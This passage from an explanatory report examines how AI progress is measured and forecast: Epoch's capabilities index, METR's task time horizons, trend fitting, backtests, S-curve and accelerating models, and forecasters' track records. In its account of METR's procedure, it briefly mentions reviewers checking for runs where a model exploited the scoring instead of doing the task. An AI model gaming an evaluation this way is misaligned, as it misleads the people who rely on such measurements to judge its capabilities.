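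Ho and colleagues point out that faulty questions make the problem worse by lowering the highest possible score. If 5% of the answers in an older benchmark's key are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and the equation puts its ability at just under 3, however capable it is.

Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated every *C*, *D* and α together. They started with all abilities and difficulties at 0 and every α at 1, then adjusted the values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

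The method works despite so many missing scores because some models took more than one benchmark. If several models score 95% on an old benchmark and 12% on a new one, the new one must be harder, and the difference in scores can be used to estimate by how much. An early model that took only the old benchmark can then be compared with a later model that took only the new one. To ensure enough overlap, Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

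The scores do not determine the scale, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every α. The scale therefore needs two fixed values. The 2025 paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its α at 1. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

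The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same equation on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version replaces least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The two reference models have no range, so every other model's range describes its position relative to them.

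Epoch AI illustrates the effect of α with two equally difficult benchmarks. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with an α of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with an α of 0.21, it needs about 13. A steep benchmark such as ARC-AGI separates similar models well but saturates sooner.

Because the units are arbitrary, only differences on the index and ratios of those differences are meaningful. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports one such ratio from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's version of the index. Changing the two reference models would not alter this ratio, but replacing the logistic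 curve with a different one could, by stretching some parts of the scale more than others.

Ho and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the choice of benchmarks. Using all the benchmarks, they estimated that the ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. When they repeated the estimate 100 times, leaving out randomly chosen benchmarks each time, most of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

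They also compared benchmarks on which AI companies had published their own scores with benchmarks on which companies had not. Abilities were estimated to be 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. With only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of companies training for particular benchmarks.

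### What a single dimension hides

A single ability score per model is enough only if better models are better at everything by corresponding amounts. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models exceeded the equation's predictions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but several fell short on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Greg Burnham at Epoch AI separately analyzed nearly the same data and found a second dimension, which he called "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

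If developers move their effort from vision to coding, the general index could keep rising at its usual pace while progress in coding speeds up. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that highly specialized models can score low despite being very capable in their own field. Forecasters can use Epoch AI's separate coding and mathematics indices for milestones in those subjects.

Comparing AI with people on a single scale is harder still. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post, points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. It models each test-taker as having four abilities instead of one. Estimating four abilities takes more data, though, and forecasters then have four trends to extrapolate.

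The index also depends on how evaluators divide up their tests. If someone split one benchmark into two of similar difficulty, its questions would get about twice the weight in the fit. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if no one has retested it. To run a fair backtest, a forecaster would need the index as it stood on the past date, or a refit using only the scores available then.

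### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, on which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, from very short ones to the research tasks in RE-Bench. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the procedure has three steps:

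- METR pays specialists to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If two people need one hour and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.
- The AI model attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it exploited the scoring instead of doing the task.
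- METR fits a logistic curve to the results and finds the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

One way to write the curve, with *t* for the length of the task and *h* for the horizon, is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The constant *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is half an hour.

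METR's equation has the same form as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the task length as the difficulty. METR takes difficulty from human working times, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the scores of AI models. METR's scale therefore has a unit that people understand, but it relies on human time being a good guide to how hard a task is for AI.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measures progress by counting doublings would overstate the first improvement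 relative to the second.

The horizon also does not measure how long an AI model can work without supervision, and it averages over very uneven results. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

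Errors in the human completion times affect the level of the horizon more than its trend. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with various allowances for such errors, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of a milestone by about five months. METR may also have used stronger specialists on the harder tasks. This possible bias remains untested and could change the doubling time as well.

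### The 16-hour limit and the newer tasks

To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take people 16 hours and a model succeeds on 16 out of 20, giving odds of 4 to 1. If *k* is 1 and these tasks alone determine the estimate, the horizon is 4 × 16, or 64 hours. With two more successes, the odds would be 9 to 1 and the horizon 144 hours. If *k* were 2, the original 16 successes would give a horizon of only 32 hours. All these estimates depend on the shape of the curve beyond the longest task, where there are no data.

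METR had tried to prevent this by adding longer tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an expansion from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger suite nearly saturated. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

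A time horizon measured in hours has no maximum, but it can still saturate in much the same way as a percentage score. When it does, the range of possible values becomes very wide instead of the trend going flat. A forecaster fitting a slope should give these late estimates little weight, or treat them as lower bounds, even though they are the most recent.

On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a newer set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present them as evidence about the capabilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the earlier suite.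 The new tasks probably have their own limit, and their lengths are likely to rely more on estimates because timing people on very long tasks is expensive.

The open-ended tasks help show how well the time horizon predicts real work. Models continued to improve exponentially on some capabilities, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Witkin had criticized the earlier tasks as unrealistic in *Against the METR graph*, partly because a computer could score all of them and few involved scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that success rates drop substantially when people judge the results as a whole.

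In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this gap affects the trend as well as the level. He cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's work, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months at one company is a short record, and staff may give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, forecasters should not assume that the automation of real research will advance at the same speed as the benchmark trend.

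### How many separate indicators there are

A forecaster may feel safer extrapolating when several indicators show the same rapid progress. Ho and colleagues found that their estimates of model ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%, across the 18 with enough data.

Some of this agreement would appear even between unrelated measurements, because both series rise over time. If a steady trend explains 92% of the variation in each of two indicators, and their departures from it are unrelated, one will still explain about 85% of the variation in the other. Shared departures from the trend are therefore better evidence. Ho and colleagues found one, a speed-up in 2024 close to the one in METR's data. This supports the view that both indicators measure something real, at least on tasks that are easy to score.

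In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined how much separate evidence the public record contains. The preprint, by a single independent author, covers 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and 27 are closed.

Only 7 of the 62 systems had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems had compute estimates, but only 8 of the closed ones did, and none of those 8 was released in 2026. All 26 systems with a METR time horizon were closed. A trend relating compute to time horizons therefore depends on seven older systems and omits the newest closed models, which matter most to a forecaster.

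The overlap may be slightly larger than Costa's figure because he used only horizons from the 1.1 suite. METR's update log shows that it had measured several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Including those older results would add more systems but mix two versions of the test.

Costa also counted the sources of the quantitative evidence in his record. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 results and similar events, or 73%. The record had 16 sources, but by a standard measure of concentration it was equivalent to one with fewer than two equally large sources. Costa probably counted the 50% and 80% horizons of each system separately, which would make 52 results from 26 systems. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 58%. The 73% figure doesn't apply to AI measurement in general, because Costa chose his sample to study compute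 and capability and left out many benchmark results that Epoch AI's index draws on.

Costa compared seven systems that had horizons on both of METR's suites. On a logarithmic scale, horizons on the new suite rose 1.21 times as fast as those on the old one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If this slope were 1, the new suite would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. With a slope of 1.21, horizons that doubled every six months on the old suite would appear to double every five months on the new one. Seven systems are too few to measure the slope precisely, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31. A forecaster should therefore fit the trend within one version or, to join old and new readings into one series, use systems tested on both to estimate the conversion and include its uncertainty in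 the forecast.

The choice of scale can matter even more. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In percentage points, scores rose 1.31 times as fast on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU. On the logistic scale that the Epoch index uses, the ratio was 0.98, close to the 1 expected if MMLU-Pro were harder by a constant amount. This mildly supports the logistic scale, although six systems are too few to settle the question and the two exams also differ in content.

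Agreement among the Epoch index, METR's horizons and individual benchmarks is good evidence that AI models are getting better at well-defined tasks with checkable answers. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of human work, because most benchmarks use tidy problems and so share the same source of error, and developers train models most effectively on such problems. A forecaster who already has ten of these benchmarks would learn more from one good series on open-ended work than from another benchmark of the same kind.

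## Fitting and testing a trend in AI progress

METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI models complete half the time, are probably the series that AI forecasters extrapolate most often. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Besides a start year, a forecaster has to choose a scale, a curve and a way of expressing uncertainty, and these choices can change a two-year forecast more than a hundredfold.

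### The scale

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log(horizon) = *a* + *b* × release date

A straight line on this scale means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially. With natural logarithms, its doubling time is 0.69/*b*.

The scale also determines how much each reading affects the fit. A curve that is 10% too high misses a 3-minute horizon by 18 seconds and a 3-hour horizon by 18 minutes. If the forecaster minimizes squared errors in minutes, the second miss counts 3,600 times as much as the first, so early models have almost no effect on the fit. On the logarithmic scale, both misses count equally. This suits the data, since errors in horizons are roughly proportional to the horizons themselves. METR (2026) says that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

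A straight line on this scale does not show that ability grows exponentially. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that phrases such as "improving exponentially" only make sense on a scale where every unit is an equal improvement, as every degree Celsius is an equal amount of warmth. He argues that no measure of AI capability has such a scale. Forecasters can still extrapolate the horizon itself.

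The trend can also depend on the success rate used to define the horizon. METR finds very similar trends for 50% and 80% horizons on its own tasks, but OpenAI's internal data look different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of its coding agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour research tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

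Drawing a logistic curve like METR's through the two success rates for each month gives these rough horizons:

| Success level | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed, because success improved more on the longer tasks and the curve became flatter. Naam, who uses the 80% horizon and adjusts for unclear tasks, also gets about 16 minutes. His conclusion that real research tasks lag far behind the benchmark trend therefore depends partly on the choice of success level. However, two success rates a month are very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizon is far shorter than the tasks used to estimate it.

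### The starting date

A longer window gives more readings, but these make the slope more precise only if it has stayed constant. METR's January 2026 results show how much the doubling time depends on the window and the set of tasks. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks (days) | Doubling time, revised tasks (days) | Growth per year, revised tasks |
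|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

METR did not retest models from before 2023 on the revised tasks, so the second figure for 2019 combines old results with new ones. The revision made growth since 2023 look faster because it lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

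The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 was limited at first. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months, but based that estimate on only six models. The shorter window would be easier to justify if the speed-up had a known cause. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and which developers have used to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found faster progress on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. It found no similar speed-up on WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could easily have missed one.

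The same cause is a reason to doubt that the fast pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Developers can multiply a small budget several times in a year, but they cannot keep doing so once it is most of what they spend.

Growth since the original report has been closer to the faster estimates. In a January post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) wrote that horizons had risen about sixfold in nine months, which implies a doubling time of about 106 days. Newsroom America reported in November that METR's earlier chart showed a doubling time of four months.

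An estimate of acceleration depends on which periods are compared. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration would be a return to normal.

It can also be hard to tell a single jump from a faster slope. Suppose an index rises by one point a month and a new model adds a one-off six points. The index gains 18 points that year, but the best forecast for the next year is a gain of 12. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that Claude Mythos Preview was such a jump, but that the company's unreleased models show continued faster growth. Outsiders cannot fully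 check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### A backtest over one year

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later with a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, according to METR's March 2026 analysis. The table shows the horizon a forecaster would have predicted for that date by starting at 60 minutes and applying different doubling times.

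| Doubling time | Forecast horizon (hours) | Available by March 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1.0 | Yes |
| 207 days, METR's original estimate | 3.2 | Yes |
| 4 months, the middle of METR's early range for 2024 onwards | 7.1 | Yes, from six models |
| 131 days, fitted since 2023 | 6.2 | No |
| 89 days, fitted since 2024 | 14.8 | No |

The long-run trend's forecast was too low by a factor of almost four, though it was much better than assuming no growth. The 89-day trend came closest, but METR fitted it to models released up to November 2025, so its data included most of the year it seems to predict.

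A fairer test of the three January 2026 trends starts from Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model METR had used to fit them. It had a horizon of 320 minutes, and Opus 4.6 came out 73 days later. Doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days predict horizons of 6.9, 7.8 and 9.4 hours for Opus 4.6. All three predictions are below its measured horizon of 12 hours but inside the confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, so this test hardly distinguishes between the trends.

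METR also revised its tasks during the year covered by the longer backtest. If the revision raised Opus 4.6's horizon by 55%, as it did GPT-5's, its horizon on the original tasks would have been about 7.7 hours, still more than twice the forecast from the long-run trend. The starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, is also uncertain because it is one model's result rather than a point on a fitted line. Its interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes, so the forecast could range from 1.7 to 5.6 hours even if the 207-day doubling time were exactly right.

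### Rolling backtests and hindsight

One year is a single test, which a method can pass by luck. A rolling backtest repeats the exercise from many past dates, always with the same rule, such as fitting a line to the last two years of readings and extending it by one year:

- Go back to a past date and keep only the readings published by then.
- Apply the rule and record the forecast.
- Divide the outcome by the forecast and take the logarithm, so that a forecast half as large as the outcome counts as much as one twice as large.
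- Move the date forward by a quarter and repeat.

Forecasters can then compare the average size of these errors with that of other rules, including the no-change forecast. The number of forecasts overstates the amount of evidence, though, because one-year forecasts made three months apart overlap for nine months, and a single surprising model can affect several of them. METR's series is also short and uneven. One version of the data has 15 record-setting models from 2019 to November 2025, and ten of them came out in 2024 or 2025.

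Choosing the window with hindsight can invalidate a test of the trend. A forecaster in 2023 could have followed the rule "use the last two years" but not the rule "start in 2024", which looks sensible only because growth later sped up. Trying ten windows and reporting the most accurate is a milder form of the same mistake, because that window probably did well partly by chance. To avoid this, a forecaster can choose the window using outcomes up to a certain date and test it only on later ones.

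Testing a forecasting rule on revised data can also introduce hindsight. Suppose a forecaster in February 2025 had measured growth from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and extended it for a year. On the original tasks, the horizon grew from 8.5 to 56 minutes, a doubling time of 175 days, which gives a forecast of 3.7 hours. On the revised tasks, it grew from 3.6 to 60 minutes, a doubling time of 117 days, which gives a forecast of 7.7 hours. The same rule looks about twice as accurate with the revised data, which did not exist in February 2025.

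### Has the curve started to bend?

No technology can improve exponentially forever, but the early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential. METR says that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that early data are a poor guide to the curve's ceiling because small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of it.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disagree in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted a simple S-curve to 15 of METR's record-setting models and found that its inflection point, where growth in hours starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. This kind of S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at that point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the fit implies a ceiling of a little over three hours.

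The result depends heavily on the scale. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizon itself, so the longest horizons had the most influence on the fit. On METR's original tasks, the record rose from 56 minutes in February 2025 to 173 minutes in November, or about 13 minutes a month, with no clear acceleration. On a linear scale, this rise looks like the middle of an S-curve.

The S-curve missed the data by about 5 minutes on average, and METR's exponential curve by about 18. But METR had fitted its curve to logarithms, so comparing the errors in minutes is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that they tested every curve on the same data used to fit it.

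They also proposed a model to explain the slowdown. It multiplies the ability of a basic language model by the benefit of training it to reason, and each factor follows its own S-curve. They put the inflection point at November 2024 for the basic model and June 2026 for reasoning. A new breakthrough could add another factor, so growth might look exponential while breakthroughs keep coming. The model predicts a plateau if there are no new breakthroughs.

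Later measurements fit neither version well. METR added Opus 4.6 less than two weeks after the date on the preprint, and the model's 12-hour horizon was more than three times the simple curve's implied ceiling. Even the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, was above that ceiling. The two-part model's forecasts stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026, so its forecast for February would also have been much too low. In November 2026, METR still found exponential growth on some capabilities, as the previous section described.

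Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They called a plateau plausible but did not claim a firm forecast. They were right that a good fit to past data cannot rule out a slowdown, but their own curve turned out to be more fragile than the exponential they criticized.

Scott Alexander uses their paper as his main example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that exponential growth has to end, but argues that people tend to expect it to end around the time they make their forecast. His other examples include repeated forecasts that the growth of solar power would level off and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would stabilize. Because he picked forecasts that failed, his examples do not show how often early predictions of a slowdown are wrong.

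For a forecaster who does not understand what drives a trend, he proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a trend should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, the chance that a trend of age *a* lasts at least *x* more years is:

*a* / (*a* + *x*)

If the AI trend began in 2019, it was about seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is then 7/9, or 78%.

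The estimate from Lindy's law also depends on the trend's starting date. If the relevant trend is the faster growth since early 2024, it was only about two years old, and the rule gives it a 50% chance of ending within another two years. The trend could also end because growth speeds up. Lindy's law therefore gives some support for expecting continued growth, but much less for expecting the horizon to keep doubling every 89 days.

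### The AI 2027 timelines model

Some forecasters expect growth to be faster than exponential. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, came with a model for estimating when AI would become a "superhuman coder". One part of the model extrapolated METR's 80% horizon, with about 40% probability on exponential growth and about 40% on a curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

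In the central case, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The next takes 4.05 months, then 3.65, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As *n* grows, this approaches 45 months, so the curve reaches infinitely many doublings in less than four years. The table compares it with two exponential curves.

| Months after the start | 80% horizon, doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
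|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.8 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 2.7 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 8.8 hours | 64 hours | About 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 22 hours | 256 hours | Infinite |

After a year, the accelerating curve is only about 20% above the exponential with the same initial pace, but after three years it is more than 150 times higher. A year of data is therefore almost useless for telling which curve is right, although the long-range forecast depends largely on that choice.

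A computational physicist who went through the model's code made this the main point of a long critique. The curve becomes infinite after 45 months whatever the starting horizon. When another reader started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely year for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The physicist also objected that the model treated the starting horizon and the 10% figure as certain, even though the 10% figure was one of the numbers that most affected the results.

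The physicist also found the arguments for acceleration weak. The forecasters had suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one hour to one week, because the longer tasks need few extra skills. The physicist doubted this, partly because models have far fewer examples of year-long work to learn from. The forecasters had also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. But shrinking delays make progress in public models look faster than the underlying progress, so this was a reason to expect slower growth.

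Two of the authors replied. They dropped the argument about release delays, agreed that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, and paid the physicist a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They also admitted that a graph they used to promote the forecast did not closely represent the model's typical results. But they defended adjusting a model by judgment where data are missing, and they still considered superhuman coders by the end of 2027 a serious possibility. They said that even if the horizon had no built-in acceleration, the rest of their model would give that outcome more than a 10% chance, because AI would speed up AI research.

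The misleading graph affected how people judged the forecast. On the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another user took this as strong evidence against the accelerating curve, which the graph showed at 4 hours by the end of 2025. The formula with its central values gives only about 2 hours after a full year. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, about a year after the start, was a little over one hour, below both of the faster curves in the table. But Naam's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview, released soon afterwards, above both, at about 4 hours. Neither estimate is strong evidence about the shape of the curve.

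The physicist was right that the extreme long-range results came from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from METR's data. But a constant doubling time is also an assumption, and it will probably lead forecasters to underestimate progress if AI speeds up AI research.

### The latest reading

Many forecasters extrapolate from the newest model, whose horizon is usually the least certain. In a March 2026 analysis, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon in several reasonable ways. The table also gives the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming Sonnet's horizon stays at 60 minutes.

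| Calculation | Opus 4.6's horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours | 97 days |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours | 109 days |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 122 days |

Strangely, a model's horizon falls if it succeeds on more of the short tasks. METR's logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve and push the 50% point towards longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

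METR also warns that errors in estimating how long tasks take people probably inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. Changes like these affect the newest models more than older ones, so they flatten the trend instead of shifting all of it down.

METR used cross-validation to compare curves. For each model, it left out one family of similar tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and used it to predict the results on the missing family. The predictions were most accurate when every model's curve had the same steepness. Estimating a separate steepness for each model added more error than it removed. Equal weights often beat estimated ones in pooling forecasts for the same reason.

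### Averaging over curves

A confidence interval for a doubling time assumes that the chosen curve and window are right. A forecaster might start from Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and project the horizon for February 2028.

| Assumption | Horizon in February 2028 (hours) |
|---|---|
| S-curve with its inflection point in February 2026 | Below 24 |
| Doubling every 196 days | 159 |
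| Doubling every 131 days | 571 |
| First doubling in 131 days, each later one 10% shorter | About 2,550 |
| Doubling every 89 days | About 3,530 |

METR's interval for the 131-day trend, from 107 to 161 days, gives forecasts of about 280 to 1,360 hours. The top of that range is about five times the bottom, whereas the highest forecast in the table is almost 150 times the lowest, or 22 times if the S-curve is excluded. A forecaster who reports only the interval around one trend therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

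How well the curves fit past data is little help in choosing among them. In one Bayesian reanalysis of METR's task results, four curves of different shapes, including one that plateaued and two that accelerated, were almost equally accurate on the existing data but gave very different forecasts.

The alternative is to give each curve a probability and average their forecasts. With equal weights, and taking the S-curve at its 24-hour limit, the ordinary mean of the five forecasts is about 1,370 hours, but the two fastest curves account for most of it. The geometric mean, about 460 hours, and the median, 571 hours, are more sensible central forecasts for a quantity that grows by percentages.

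But averaging the horizons hides how much the curves differ. To forecast an event, it is better to calculate its probability under each curve and average those probabilities. Suppose we want the probability that the horizon will exceed 1,000 hours, about half a working year. The 131-day trend, with its published interval, gives a probability of about 8%. Weighting all five curves equally gives about 42%, because the horizon exceeds 1,000 hours on two of the other four.

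Equal weights are only a starting point. After each new reading, forecasters should multiply each curve's weight by the probability it gave that reading, which shifts weight towards the curves that predicted it best. Suppose forecasts of Opus 4.6's horizon are typically off by a factor of 1.65 in either direction. Extrapolated from Opus 4.5, the 89-day trend predicted 9.4 hours and the 196-day trend predicted 6.9. The 12-hour reading was then about 1.6 times as probable under the 89-day trend, so equal starting weights become only 62% and 38%. The reading was about 20 times as probable under the 89-day trend as under a plateau slightly above three hours. One new model can therefore be strong evidence against a particular ceiling, but choosing between two growth rates takes several more readings or a longer wait between them.

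## How trends and forecasters have done on AI questions

Few studies have scored people and simple trend rules on the same questions. The most direct comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They received 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025.

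### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants' forecasts with those of two algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either algorithm. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that it beat the trend.

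The large gain from taking the median suggests that much of what individuals added to the trend was noise. Even with much of that noise averaged out, the participants' median forecast was not measurably better than the trend.

The mix of questions favoured the algorithms. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, which a no-change forecast gets right, or slow-moving quantities that followed their trends. The comparison also combines AI with subjects such as carbon capture and nuclear weapons, so it does not show whether trend forecasts were more accurate than the participants' forecasts on AI.

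On AI, the participants clearly expected too little. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the results that AI systems actually achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (broad multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
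| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How strongly these averages count against the forecasters depends on how closely the four results were related. Suppose each figure is the chance that a forecaster gave to a result at least as good as the real one. If the four results were unrelated, a well-calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less about once in 1,000 times, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. If they all depended on how fast language models would improve, the chances would be about one in ten and one in four. The true chances are somewhere in between, so the superforecasters' result is fairly strong evidence of a mistake, and the experts' result is weaker evidence.

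The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Adjusting all technology forecasts toward faster progress would therefore have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

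Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all the short-run questions, though superforecasters were closer on climate technology and experts were closer on AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. Their advantage may therefore not carry over to AI benchmarks three years ahead.

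Part of the underestimate probably came from forecasters expecting slow growth in the resources behind AI progress. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the participants' forecasts with the growth rates in a model by Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending on training to grow by 6 to 11% a year and experts by 6 to 20%, while Epoch AI's range was 34 to 91%. Over five years, spending would grow 1.7-fold at the top of the superforecasters' range and more than fourfold at the bottom of Epoch AI's.

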